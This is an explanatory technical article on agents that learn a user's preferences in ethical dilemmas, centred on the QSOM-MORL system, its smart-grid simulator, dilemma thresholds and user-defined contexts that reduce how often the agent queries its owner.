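# Agents that learn a user's preferences for ethical dilemmas and ask fewer questions over time

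## What the agent asks and why it should ask less

An agent that learns a user's preferences for ethical dilemmas is a program that makes decisions for someone, asks that person about some of the hard ones, and uses the answers to settle later decisions without asking again. A dilemma, in the ordinary sense, is a situation in which values conflict and every choice leaves something to regret. This idea is part of machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethical considerations into automated decisions. Many of its techniques come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical feedback on its actions.

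Suppose a program controls the heating in a house, and at two in the morning in January a bedroom has cooled to 18 °C. The program can run the heat pump to warm the people sleeping there, which uses a lot of electricity, or leave it off and let the room stay cold. The owner cares about both comfort and the environment, and the program can't determine from temperature or electricity readings which should take priority that night.

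### From values to numbers

Comfort and the environment are moral values here, meaning things that the user wants respected. A program cannot measure either of them directly, so its designers give it objectives, which are measurable stand-ins with their own reward signals. The objective for comfort might be based on how many degrees a room is below 20 °C. An agent can score perfectly on this objective and still fail to respect the value, for instance by holding a room at exactly 20 °C for a child with a fever. In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin distinguish values from objectives because some values, such as human dignity, may be impossible to define formally, although a designer can still penalise particular violations of them.

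In reinforcement learning, the agent observes a situation, takes an action, receives a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward over time. It learns each action's interest, usually called the Q-value, which is the long-run reward to expect after taking that action in that situation. If r₁, r₂, r₃, … are the rewards that follow and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the interest is the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so later rewards count for less.

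Standard reinforcement learning needs each reward to be a single number. With two objectives, the designer has to squeeze two scores into one, an operation known as scalarisation, and usually does it with a weighted sum. The reward in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) is typical. Leaving out two scaling constants, it is

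reward = −ω × (heating and cooling power) − (1 − ω) × (degrees outside the band from 20 to 26 °C),

where the degrees add up over eight zones of the building and ω, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Suppose that on our January night the heat pump draws 3 kW and keeps a single bedroom within the band, while an idle system draws 0.5 kW and leaves the room 2 degrees too cold. With ω = 0.4 heating scores −1.2 and idling −1.4, so the agent heats. With ω = 0.5 heating scores −1.5 and idling −1.25, so it doesn't. The decision flips at about 0.44. Whoever typed in the weight took the moral decision, probably months earlier and with no particular night in mind.

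The weight also matters in practice. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compared several controllers on a simulated building with a heat pump. The weight on discomfort and the choice between a soft penalty and a hard limit together affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did.

### What an average hides

Now let the agent keep its scores apart. The interest of an action becomes a vector, a list with one number per objective. The thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* gives an example with three actions, which fits the heating case if the first number stands for well-being and the second for environmental sustainability:

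| Action | Interests | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Heat a little | [0.5, 0.5] | 0.5 |
| Heat fully | [1, 0] | 0.5 |
| Leave the heating off | [0, 1] | 0.5 |

An agent that sees only the last column has no reason to prefer any of the three actions, because their scores are equal. The user would see one compromise and two sacrifices. Taking the minimum of the scores instead of the average doesn't fix this, because 0.2 and 0.2 have the same minimum as 0.2 and 0.8. Any function that turns several numbers into one will give some very different outcomes the same score.

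Unequal weights break the tie, but they never favour the compromise, heating a little. If well-being has weight w and sustainability 1 − w, heating fully scores w, leaving the heating off scores 1 − w, and heating a little scores 0.5 whatever w is. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the compromise can at best tie, when w = 0.5. If a user prefers the compromise, no weights can express that preference. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe the same effect for a self-driving car that trades speed against comfort, where one reasonable policy cannot be selected by any weighted sum.

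The agent can make some comparisons without weights. One action dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, an action with interests [0.5, 0.5] dominates one with [0.4, 0.3], so the agent can discard the second without asking the user. The actions that no other action dominates form the Pareto front. All three actions in the table are on it, so the agent needs information about the user to choose among them.

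Separate scores also make a decision easier to dispute. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has smashed a vase. With one blended score, the robot can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate scores, it can report that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then object that the estimate about the dog is wrong, or that a small risk of a harmless bump was worth taking, and each objection calls for a different fix.

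### Why not settle it all in advance

Some researchers hold that a single number per outcome is always enough. It would be if the designer knew exactly how much the user valued every combination of outcomes, because the agent could then rank them all without asking. The dispute is over how the designer would get that knowledge. Engineers who pick the weights by trial and error, as Hayes and colleagues describe, guess both the user's priorities and the behaviour that a given weight will produce. They stop at the first result that looks acceptable, so they may miss better ones.

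Asking users to set the weights at the outset leaves the guesswork to people with less training for it. Chaput and colleagues point out that weights and the resulting behaviour have no linear relation, so a person who raises the weight on ecology by a tenth can't foresee what the house will do. The same weight can also produce different trade-offs in different places. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), a learned controller improved comfort but used more energy. When scored with a range of weights, the comfort gain roughly offset the extra energy in London and New York, and far outweighed it in three other cities. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark that covers thousands of simulated buildings, deals with part of the problem by rescaling each term to the building type and to a baseline controller. One weight can then represent the same trade-off in every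 building, but the agent still has to learn which weight a given household wants.

The household may also not want the same weight all year. In an example from Chaput and colleagues, someone who can't stand the cold may put comfort before ecology in winter. The same person may have no such priority in July, when saving energy means only a warm evening. Their preference is consistent but depends on the situation, so a single weight for the whole year misdescribes it. From here on, a "context" is a set of situations that the user wants settled in the same way.

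The user could write one rule per context. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) describes a planner that works roughly this way. Its car puts travel time first on a highway and pedestrian safety first in a busy urban area. In a construction zone, it puts avoiding uneven surfaces first, then pedestrian safety, then speed. A stretch of road can be urban and under construction at once, so the contexts need a ranking too. The planner can infer which context applies where from expert demonstrations, but someone still has to supply the orderings. That is manageable with three contexts, but a household that distinguishes five outdoor temperatures, four times of day, three electricity prices and whether someone is ill has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations. The household will never have thought about most of them, and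 some will never occur.

Designers can also exclude a requirement from the agent's trade-offs. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, describes controllers that enforce a ventilation standard as a hard constraint, whatever the agent has learned. This suits requirements that hold in every context. A hard constraint on comfort, however, settles the trade-off the same way every night. In the tests by Liebeskind and colleagues, the hard limits led to fewer comfort violations but higher energy use than the soft penalties.

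If the agent asks during operation, the user faces only situations that actually arise and chooses among the real options. But frequent questions try the user's patience, and a heating controller that wakes its owner at two every morning to ask a question is worse than a thermostat.

### What a question can look like

A query is one question put to a human. In the simplest form, the agent shows the available actions and the user picks one. QSOM-MORL, a system that Chaput and colleagues built for ethical dilemmas, works this way. The agent can carry out the chosen action immediately, but it learns less about why the user chose it, and so less about what to do when the options change.

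A pairwise comparison asks which of two options is better. It is quicker to answer, and the options can be whole courses of events, not just things the agent could do right now. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), people compare two courses of events on a single value (which of these is more comfortable?) and then overall (which do you prefer?), and may say they are indifferent. The algorithm learns what a value means in practice from the single-value answers, and how much weight people give to each value from the overall answers.

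An open question ("What matters to you about the temperature at night?") can reveal a reason that no designer foresaw, such as a sick child or a sleeping cat, but someone or something has to interpret the reply.

Agents can also learn without asking, by watching what people do. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that rewards inferred from good behaviour may only separate the best actions from the rest, giving little indication of which of two imperfect actions is preferable. This warning is especially relevant to dilemmas, where every option is imperfect.

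To learn from comparisons, an agent needs a model of how preferences produce answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians. It gives each option a utility, a number for how much the user values it, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(uA − uB))).

The prediction depends only on the difference between the utilities. The predicted probability that the user picks A is 0.5 when the difference is 0, 0.73 when it is 1, 0.88 when it is 2, and 0.95 when it is 3. With several objectives, an option's utility is often a weighted sum of its scores, and the agent tries to learn the weights.

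Suppose the agent considers two possibilities equally likely: the user's utility for heating is either 1 higher or 1 lower than for idling. The user picks heating. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user prefers heating rises from 0.5 to 0.73. A second answer in favour of heating raises it to 0.88, and a third to 0.95. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and the utilities are fixed, so an occasional contrary answer counts as noise around a settled preference. But people sometimes answer the same moral question differently on different days, and the formula treats a slip and a change of mind the same way.

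### Four ways to ask less

The simplest way to ask less is for the agent to act alone when some action is good enough. The user sets a standard, such as at least 80% of the attainable comfort and 50% of the attainable saving, and the agent asks only when no action meets it. On a mild night, some action usually does. The user has to set the standard sensibly, because the agent may settle matters the user wanted to hear about if it is too low, and will go back to asking every night if it is impossibly high.

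An agent can also use contexts to reuse an answer in similar situations. If the owner chose to heat on one freezing night, the agent heats on the next. But situations that look similar to the agent may differ in ways that matter to the owner. The owner may have chosen heat because a guest was asleep in the spare room, which no sensor recorded, and wouldn't give the same answer once the guest has left.

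A third way to ask fewer questions is to ask better ones. In active learning, the agent chooses the next question by how much information it expects from the answer. It would learn nothing about which of the two possible users it has from a comparison that both would answer the same way. If the two prefer opposite options, each by a utility of 1, the answer yields 0.16 bits on average, where a bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If each prefers their option by 3, the answer yields 0.72 bits, more than four times as much for the same effort by the user. All of this assumes that the model of the user is roughly right.

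Finally, the agent can stop asking when an answer would help the owner less than the interruption would bother them. Suppose the agent is 90% sure the owner wants heating, a wrong choice loses 2 units of utility, and an interruption loses 0.3. A reliable answer would save 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units on average, so the agent should just heat. At 70% confidence, the answer would save 0.6 units, so the agent should ask. If the same answer will settle ten nights, the agent should ask even at 90% confidence, because the answer would save 2 units for a single interruption. But if the owner's reply is wrong one time in five, asking at 70% confidence cuts the risk of error only from 0.3 to 0.2. That saves 0.2 units for one night, so the agent should not ask. Some methods provably limit the number of queries; Deschamps and colleagues cite one called GUTS, an algorithm that learns a user's utility function.

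The obvious measure of success is the query rate, the number of queries divided by the number of decisions. If an agent asks 30 times in its first thousand decisions and twice in its second thousand, its query rate falls from 3% to 0.2%. The rate depends on which decisions are counted. Over all two thousand it is 1.6%, and this cumulative rate keeps falling after the last query because the number of decisions grows.

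A falling query rate does not show that the agent decides correctly. The controller with a fixed weight of 0.4 has a query rate of zero whether or not that weight matches the owner's preferences. An agent that asks once, in January, hears that comfort comes first, and applies this answer to the next hundred decisions has a query rate of 1%. If forty of those decisions fall in summer, when the owner would have put ecology first, the agent is wrong forty times. Because it has stopped asking, its records contain no evidence of these errors. To find them, someone has to ask the owner what they would have chosen in a sample of the decisions the agent made alone, which requires more queries and assumes that the owner's second answer is better evidence than the first.

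## How QSOM-MORL decides that it must ask

QSOM-MORL asks its user a question when none of the actions it has learned is good enough on every moral value and no earlier answer covers the situation. To apply this rule, the agent must know which actions it could take, how well each one serves each value, and what the user considers good enough. Chaput and colleagues therefore split the process into two phases. In the bootstrap phase, the agent explores a simulator without a user, learning actions and how well each one serves each value. In the deployment phase, it stops learning actions and checks whether any of the ones it has meets the user's standard.

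### The simulated neighbourhood

The simulator models a small smart grid, a neighbourhood whose buildings share and trade electricity. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, used it to test QSOM, the single-objective algorithm that QSOM-MORL extends. Each agent manages one household, office or school. A local hydropower plant supplies energy to all the buildings. They also produce a little of their own, for instance from solar panels, and store it in batteries. They can also buy from a national grid, whose power comes from more polluting sources.

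At each step an agent receives 11 numbers. Eight of them, such as the hour and the energy available, describe the neighbourhood, and all agents see them. The other three, such as the charge in its battery, describe the agent's own building and stay private. The agent responds with six numbers that set amounts such as how much energy to take from the local grid, draw from the battery or buy. All 17 numbers lie between 0 and 1, so no quantity outweighs the others just because its unit produces larger numbers.

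The agent's four objectives are well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability. The simulator's documentation, *The SmartGrid use-case*, gives an example of how they conflict. When there isn't enough local energy for everyone, an agent that takes all it needs leaves a neighbour short, which is bad for equity. If it buys the missing energy from the national grid instead, it harms the environment and perhaps the household's budget. If it consumes less, its own residents are uncomfortable.

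Each objective has its own reward, which comes from arguments about the agent's last action. Chaput (2023) explained the method in a talk, *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*. For each moral value, a designer writes arguments that the action respected the value and arguments that it didn't, and specifies which arguments defeat which others. One way to compute the reward is to divide the number of undefeated arguments in favour by the total number of undefeated arguments. With three undefeated arguments in favour and one against, the reward is 0.75. An earlier system merged the four rewards into one number, but QSOM-MORL keeps them separate.

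The simulator is deliberately simple. *Ethical Smart Grid* (Scheirlinck, Chaput and Hassas, 2023), which documents the public version, warns that agents trained in it could not run a real grid. Tests in the simulator can show that the method works as designed, but not how well it would manage an actual building.

### Turning endless situations into a table

QSOM stores interests in a table with one row per situation and one column per action. The rows can't be raw observations, because an agent almost never sees the same 11 numbers twice. There are also too many possible actions to give each one a column. Even two action parameters, each running from 0 to 1,000 watt-hours in steps of one, allow 1,001 × 1,001 combinations, more than a million.

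The algorithm solves both problems with self-organising maps. A self-organising map is a grid of units, each of which holds a typical example called a prototype. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm finds the nearest prototype and moves it towards the observation, along with a smaller move for the neighbouring prototypes. After many observations, the prototypes are spread across the kinds of situation that occur. The agent can then treat each observation as if it were the nearest prototype.

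In *Learning behaviours*, an earlier chapter of his doctoral thesis, Chaput found that QSOM worked best with a 12 × 12 map of situations and a 3 × 3 map of actions, which make a table of 144 rows and nine columns. QSOM-MORL stores four interests in each cell, one per objective, for a total of 5,184 numbers. It has to compare these interests to recognise a dilemma and show them to the user, so it needs them in a readable form. A neural network could do without the table, but its interests would be hard to read from its internal weights.

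### Finding actions worth offering

The map of situations learns from observations that the simulator supplies. There is no such data for actions, because nobody knows in advance which ones are right, so the agent finds good actions by trial. It takes a stored action, adds a little random noise to the six parameters, and carries out the result. The noise follows a bell curve, so most trials stay close to the stored action and a few land further away. If the altered action does better than expected, the agent shifts the stored action towards it.

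With a single objective, "better than expected" means

r + γ max Q(s′, j′) > Q(s, j).

On the left are the reward r that the perturbed action earned and the discounted interest of the best action j′ in the new situation s′. On the right is the interest of the stored action j in the old situation s. With four objectives both sides become lists, and the comparison no longer has a clear meaning, because [0.8, 0.4] is neither greater nor smaller than [0.4, 0.8]. QSOM-MORL restores the comparison with a list of weights, ρ:

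ρ·r + γ max (ρ·Q(s′, j′)) > ρ·Q(s, j).

The dot stands for a weighted sum. (The conference paper prints "argmax" in place of "max", which would return the label of an action instead of a value. The thesis has the maximum.)

A single list of weights would lead the agent to a single kind of action. With equal weights, for example, it would reject an action that is better for the environment but worse on average, even though some users would want that action. Chaput and colleagues therefore train five exploration profiles, each with its own maps, table and weights. One generalist profile gives each objective a weight of 0.25, and four specialist profiles each give a different objective a weight of 0.9 and the others about 0.033.

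The small weights let a specialist favor actions that improve the other objectives. Suppose a stored action has interests [0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3] and a perturbed version receives rewards of [0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4]. Ignoring later rewards, the specialist for the first objective scores the stored action at 0.75 and the perturbed one at 0.76, so it keeps the perturbed one. If the other objectives had weights of zero, both actions would have scored the same.

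Gains elsewhere can make up for a small loss on the specialist's own objective, although the team also claims that the low weights prevent this. The weights prevent it only when the loss is larger. If the perturbed action earns 0.78 on the first objective and 0.4 on the rest, its score is 0.742 and the agent rejects it. If it earns 0.79 on the first objective, its score is 0.751 and the agent accepts it, despite the small loss on the value in which the profile specialises.

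QSOM-MORL uses these weights only to explore, never to choose an action for a user. They still affect what the user can be offered, because they determine which actions the agent explores. Chaput acknowledges in the thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* that two profiles may settle in different regions and leave good actions between them undiscovered. He suggests that the agent could use a form of artificial curiosity to search the gaps.

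### Giving every action a fair trial

Reinforcement learning usually favours actions that have already done well, since the aim is to collect reward. That would be a mistake here, because errors in the estimates for rarely tried actions could make the agent ask the user unnecessary questions. Suppose the agent has tried one action many times and estimates its interests at [0.8, 0.7]. It has tried another only once, got lucky, and estimates [1, 0.3]. This looks like a trade-off that the user should settle. But if the second action's true interests are [0.75, 0.3], the first action is better on both counts and the agent doesn't need to ask.

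No user depends on the agent during the bootstrap phase, so it can try poor actions as often as good ones. Chaput first let it pick at random, but the counts were uneven: within a single situation, the standard deviation of the number of trials per action averaged 2.4 and reached 6.6. He then made the agent always pick the action it had tried least in that situation, and the average fell to 0.4. The final version breaks ties at random, and no action can be more than one trial ahead of another in the same situation. The agent cannot control how often each situation occurs, so the interests for rarer situations rest on less evidence.

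The five profiles learned alongside 26 ordinary agents (20 households, five offices and a school), so they had to cope with other agents' demand for energy. When the bootstrap phase ends, QSOM-MORL freezes the profiles and merges them. The deployed agent has 45 actions available in every situation, nine from each profile.

Freezing keeps the comparison fair, but it gives up the continual learning that Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin built into QSOM so that agents could adapt as society's values shift. A frozen agent cannot learn new actions if the neighbourhood changes or if designers revise the rewards. Chaput proposes returning to the bootstrap phase at intervals, which requires an up-to-date simulator. Alternatively, the agent could keep learning in deployment and record how uncertain each interest is, but the interface would have to explain to users that the agent has learned more about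 some options than others.

### What the bootstrap phase achieved

To check what the agents had learned, Chaput and colleagues ran the bootstrap phase for 10,000 steps, then replaced the user with 20 random lists of weights. For each list, an agent spent another 10,000 steps taking whichever action had the highest weighted interest. Its score on each objective was its average reward for that objective over those steps.

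The agents traded some objectives off against others. One agent scored about 0.8 on well-being and affordability, among the highest, but only about 0.4 on equity, the lowest of any agent. Every agent came close to a perfect score on at least one objective, but all 20 stayed near 0.2 on environmental sustainability, whatever weight they gave it.

The team summarised the results with two standard measures. One of them, hypervolume, is the share of all possible score combinations that at least one agent matches or beats on every objective. The team calls the result, 0.103, low. A single agent that scored 0.57 on all four objectives would have done slightly better, since 0.57⁴ is 0.106. The environmental objective explains much of the low value. If no agent scores above about 0.2 on it, the hypervolume can't exceed about 0.2, even with perfect scores on the other three.

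Sparsity measures the distance between neighbouring solutions on the Pareto front. It was 0.023, and the team takes this low figure to mean that the front has no gaps. But sparsity is also low when solutions crowd together, as they did on the environmental objective. The team warns that both measures depend heavily on the weights used. The weights also limit what the test can detect, because a weighted sum can miss a compromise that the agent has learned.

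Chaput's thesis chapter reports better results. When he compared the learned interests with the best possible ones, he found actions that did well on each of the four values, though environmental sustainability was again the hardest. The two results are compatible because an agent may have good actions in some situations and still average 0.2 over 10,000 steps. Both suggest that a user who cares a lot about the environment will often find the agent's options disappointing.

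### Why the first definition flagged everything

Once the agent has 45 actions and their interests, it needs to test whether the situation is a dilemma. Chaput started from Bonnemains's 2019 doctoral thesis, which defines a dilemma as a situation with at least two possible decisions, each unsatisfactory either in itself or because of its consequences. Chaput's first version counted an action as unsatisfactory if another action had a higher interest on at least one objective. Heating the bedroom fully is then unsatisfactory because leaving the heating off would be better for the environment, and leaving it off is unsatisfactory because the room would be cold. In practice, a situation was a dilemma whenever the Pareto front contained more than one action.

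This captures the regret in a dilemma, but it was useless as a rule for when to ask. In Chaput's experiments, the Pareto front always contained more than one action, so the agent would have asked at every step.

Part of the problem is that the Pareto front ignores the size of a difference. An action with interests [0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9] does not dominate one with [0.900001, 0, 0, 0], because the second scores a millionth higher on the first objective. Almost anyone would choose the first action without regret. The exploration profiles add to the problem because they are designed to find actions with different strengths, which rarely dominate one another.

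The more objectives there are, the less likely the front is to contain only one action. With four objectives, that action must be the best on all four (leaving ties aside). If the interests of 45 actions were independent random numbers, this would happen once in about 91,000 situations, compared with once in 45 for two objectives. Real interests aren't independent, but conflicts between objectives make a single best action even less likely. In the later test by Chaput and colleagues, the smallest front had five actions and the average was 16.

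### Letting the user define "good enough"

The failed definition depended on whether the agent could have done better on at least one objective, which is nearly always true. The revised definition depends on whether the agent can do well enough on every objective, so it needs a scale that users can understand and a threshold on that scale.

An interest of 6 is hard to interpret on its own, because interests add up rewards over time and grow during training. QSOM-MORL therefore keeps a second table of theoretical interests, which it updates in the same way and at the same moments as the first, except that it replaces every reward with 1, the maximum. The theoretical interest is what an action's interest would be if every reward had been perfect. Dividing the actual interest by the theoretical one gives a ratio between 0 and 1, called the action's satisfaction of that objective. An interest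 of 6 is good if the theoretical interest is 7 (86%) and mediocre if it is 10 (60%).

The user then sets an ethical threshold for each objective, which is the lowest satisfaction they will accept. An action is acceptable if it reaches the threshold on every objective. A situation is a dilemma if no available action is acceptable.

One of Chaput's slides lists three actions with interests [3, 4, 3.5, 3], [1, 2, 3.5, 3] and [5, 3, 2.5, 3], and another gives the thresholds 50%, 75%, 50% and 60%. If the theoretical interest is 5 throughout, the first action satisfies the four objectives at 60%, 80%, 70% and 60%, so it is acceptable and the agent can act alone. The other two actions both miss the 75% threshold on the second objective. If another user wants 65% on the fourth objective, none of the actions is acceptable, because all three reach only 60% there. The same situation is then a dilemma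 for this user, and the agent has to ask.

A single list of thresholds is rigid, because people often accept less of one thing if they get more of another. Chaput and colleagues therefore allow several lists joined by "or". In their example, a user accepts at least 60% on both ecology and well-being, or 80% on ecology with only 50% on well-being. In symbols, if Q_k is an action's interest on objective k, T_k its theoretical interest, and ζ_{i,k} the threshold for objective k in list i, the action is acceptable when

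there is a list i such that Q_k / T_k ≥ ζ_{i,k} for every objective k.

A threshold of zero removes an objective from a list. If there were only one list, the agent would then ignore that objective altogether, but a user with several lists can leave affordability out of one and require it in another.

### Three actions and two standards

Suppose an agent can choose among three actions on a cold night, and only well-being and environmental sustainability are at stake. All theoretical interests are equal, so we can use the satisfactions in place of the interests.

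| Action | Well-being | Environment | Sum | Acceptable at (0.6, 0.6)? | Acceptable at (0.6, 0.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: heat from the grid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | No | Yes |
| B: heat very little | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | No | No |
| C: heat from the battery | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.2 | No | Yes |

With thresholds of 0.6 on both objectives, no action passes both. A and C fall short on the environment and B falls short on well-being, so the agent asks the user. If the user lowers the environmental threshold to 0.5, A and C pass and the agent acts without asking.

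QSOM-MORL takes A, because it picks the acceptable action with the highest sum of interests, and A's 1.3 beats C's 1.2. B has the highest sum of all, but its 0.5 on well-being rules it out. A user who wanted a balance might have preferred C, which is above both thresholds by a small margin. The agent can't know this, because the thresholds record only what the user will tolerate, not which tolerable action the user would prefer, so it falls back on a sum with equal weights. The rest of the system avoids blended scores like this one, which is used in exactly the cases that the user doesn't see.

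Adding an alternative with "or" can change the agent's choice in a way that users may not expect. Suppose the user keeps (0.6, 0.5) and adds (0.5, 0.8) as an alternative, because they would tolerate a cooler room if the environmental gain were large. B now passes as well, and since it has the highest sum, the agent switches from A to B. Well-being drops from 0.8 to 0.5, although the user meant only to permit B.

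### Dilemmas without a conflict, and the reverse

In ordinary use, a dilemma requires conflicting values, but QSOM-MORL counts any situation with no acceptable action as a dilemma. Suppose the agent has only one action, which satisfies each of its two objectives to degree 0.3, and both thresholds are 0.6. This counts as a dilemma, although there is nothing to trade off. The same is true if there is a second action that satisfies each objective to degree 0.2, since the first is better on both. Bonnemains's definition excludes the single-action case by requiring at least two decisions.

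A question in such a case can still be useful as a warning that things are going badly. But the user can't tell whether the neighbourhood is so short of energy that nobody could do better, or the agent has failed to learn a better action. Given the scores near 0.2 on the environmental objective, the second explanation will often be plausible. A user who assumes the agent's options are the only ones may then make a painful sacrifice that a better-trained agent would have avoided. For this reason, Chaput cautions users against following the system blindly. The agent could at least identify the clearest cases by checking whether the Pareto front contains more than one action. If it doesn't, the agent could report a shortfall instead of asking for a choice.

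The definition also misses real conflicts. Suppose both thresholds are 0.6, and the agent can choose an action at (0.95, 0.6), which gives the user a very warm house, or one at (0.6, 0.95), which gives a very green one. People who share those thresholds could disagree strongly about which to choose, but both actions pass, so the agent doesn't ask. Chaput and colleagues answer that the user approved such actions in advance by setting the thresholds. That is a fair defence of the agent's authority to act, but the conflict remains, and the user never learns of it. A dilemma in QSOM-MORL is therefore closer to a situation in which the user has approved no action in advance than to a conflict between values.

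The scale has its own weakness, because an action's interest includes future rewards as well as the present one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value that worked best for QSOM, perfect rewards from now on add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, of which the present step contributes only 1. An action that scores zero on well-being now but leads to perfect scores from then on has an interest of 9, or 90% satisfaction. So even if a user requires 80%, the agent may leave the bedroom freezing without asking if it expects warm nights to follow.

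Those expected nights also assume that the agent will keep choosing by the same profile's weights, because each profile learned to estimate future rewards that way during training. The environmental specialist's estimates, for example, are based on later decisions that also favour the environment. In deployment, the agent may take one action from that profile and, an hour later, one from the comfort specialist, so the later decisions differ from those the first estimate assumed. Adding a threshold on the immediate reward to the one on long-run interest would protect users from a single very bad night, but it would also produce more questions.

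### Thresholds that are too high or too low

The agent asks questions constantly if its thresholds are too high, and if they are too low it settles matters that the user wanted to decide. QSOM-MORL settles those matters by the highest sum of interests, which may not match the user's preferences at all.

Chaput argues in the thesis chapter that users should prefer high thresholds. Setting a threshold too high wastes time, but the agent doesn't act against the user's wishes without consulting them. In systems that ask users for weights, he says, a badly chosen weight leads directly to unwanted actions, and the agent doesn't ask a question that would reveal the mistake.

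The argument is sound as long as questions disturb users little and users answer them carefully. With the figures used earlier for the heating controller, where a wrong choice loses 2 units of utility and an interruption loses 0.3, a question about a single night is worthwhile only if the agent's own choice would be wrong more than 15% of the time. If a user's thresholds trigger questions far below that level, the interruptions lose more utility than they save, and the user may start clicking any answer to dismiss them.

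The prototype also requires the user to answer immediately, even at night. Chaput suggests the agent could instead take a default action, such as a random one or the one with the highest average interest, and put the dilemma on a list for later. But the agent also chooses the action with the highest average when thresholds are too low. With such a default, high thresholds would no longer prevent unwanted actions when a decision can't wait, though the user would at least find out about them.

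Setting the thresholds well is hard even for an expert. Chaput played the user in his own experiment and set them so high that all 10,000 steps counted as dilemmas. The threshold test is supposed to let the agent handle simple situations alone, but here it didn't reduce the number of questions. Chaput still had to answer only 42, because the agent reused his answers. He called the experiment a worst case, since lower thresholds would have meant fewer dilemmas.

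Chaput suspects that an agent with many moral values would find dilemmas almost everywhere, and a rough calculation supports him. Suppose each of the 45 actions has an even chance of meeting each threshold, independently of the others. With four values, about 5% of situations would have no action that meets every threshold, and with ten values, about 96% would. To keep the number of questions steady, the user would have to lower the thresholds each time the designers added a value, which would protect each value less.

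Showing users what the agent can achieve before they choose thresholds would help. Someone who knows that the agent rarely achieves much on the environmental objective would not set the same threshold for it as for well-being. Chaput warns, however, that users might lower their expectations to fit the machine and "reduce the desirable to the automatable". He also mentions, but did not test, the idea that the agent could instead learn the thresholds from dilemmas that people have already settled. Users would then not have to choose percentages, but the agent would have to infer from a few choices how much of each value a person is willing to give up.

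## How QSOM-MORL reuses answers and what its tests found

When QSOM-MORL asks a question, the user chooses an action and defines the context in which the agent should take it again. In Chaput's test of his own system, high thresholds made all 10,000 steps dilemmas, but the agent settled them all by reusing 42 answers. The number of questions this saves depends mostly on how large the user makes each context.

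### One question from start to finish

In the earlier example of the cold night, the agent could heat from the grid, heat very little or heat from the battery, and the user wanted at least 0.6 on both well-being and the environment. No action meets both thresholds and no earlier answer applies, so the agent has to ask the user. Comparing 45 actions would be tedious, so the agent shortens the list first.

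The agent first discards every action that another one dominates. In the test by Chaput and colleagues, this left 5 to 28 of the 45 actions. If two of the remaining actions differ by less than 3% on each of their six parameters, the agent removes one, because both would have practically the same effect. The user then had 2 to 7 actions to choose from, four on average. The thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* gives slightly different ranges, 8 to 25 before near-duplicates were removed and 2 to 6 after.

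The filter compares what the actions do rather than how well they score. Few users would care whether the agent consumes 600 or 590 watt-hours. But two actions with almost equal interests can be very different in practice, for instance if one buys energy and the other drains the battery, and Chaput wants the user to see that choice. The result can depend on the order in which the agent compares the actions. Suppose three actions differ only in the energy they take from the local grid, at 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 of the maximum. The agent can drop the other two if it keeps the middle one, but if it keeps the lowest, it drops only the middle one and the user sees two options. The order matters little here because the actions are so similar.

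The user makes the choice in a prototype window with several tabs. One tab shows the current situation, with sliders for a lower and an upper bound on each of the 11 observations. Another shows the parameters of the remaining actions as bar charts with a dashed line for the average, so the user can see, for example, that one action takes twice as much energy from the grid as average. A third shows the interests in the same way and marks the best attainable value. The window displays the hour on a 24-hour clock because few people would recognise 0.125 as 3 a.m. The sliders appear first, although Chaput notes that starting with the actions may be better, because seeing the conflict could help the user decide which situations belong together. He expects the interface to confuse most lay users.

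Suppose the user chooses to heat from the battery at 2:00, when the battery is 70% full. They decide that the same answer should hold between midnight and 6:00 whenever the battery is at least half full, and leave the other nine observations unrestricted. The agent stores these bounds with the chosen action. If it meets a dilemma at 4:00 the next night with the battery at 60%, it heats from the battery without asking, but if the battery is at 40% the night after, it asks again.

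A context is therefore a box in the space of observations. If b_k and B_k are the lower and upper bounds on observation k, the context recognises a situation with observations o₁, …, o₁₁ when

b_k ≤ o_k ≤ B_k for every k from 1 to 11.

The agent asks a question if even one observation falls outside its bounds, unless another context covers the situation. The hour is a single number that resets to zero at midnight, so a context can't run from 22:00 to 6:00 without including the whole day. A user who wants one rule for the night has to define one context for the evening and another for the early morning, and answer two questions.

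### Why the user draws the boundaries

The agent has to group dilemmas because exact repeats are rare. A choice at 2:00 and the same choice at 2:01 should count as one dilemma, but the same choice at 7:00 may be a different one. In the work the thesis chapter describes, Chaput first tried to make the agent form the groups itself.

The first method for deciding when to reuse an answer relied on the agent's existing maps of situations. Each of the five exploration profiles matches an observation to one of its 144 prototypes, so every situation corresponds to a list of five labels, such as [3, 1, 12, 44, 5]. The agent treated dilemmas with the same list as one context. Because it looks up interests by prototype, these dilemmas have the same actions with the same interests, so the user's earlier choice is always available again.

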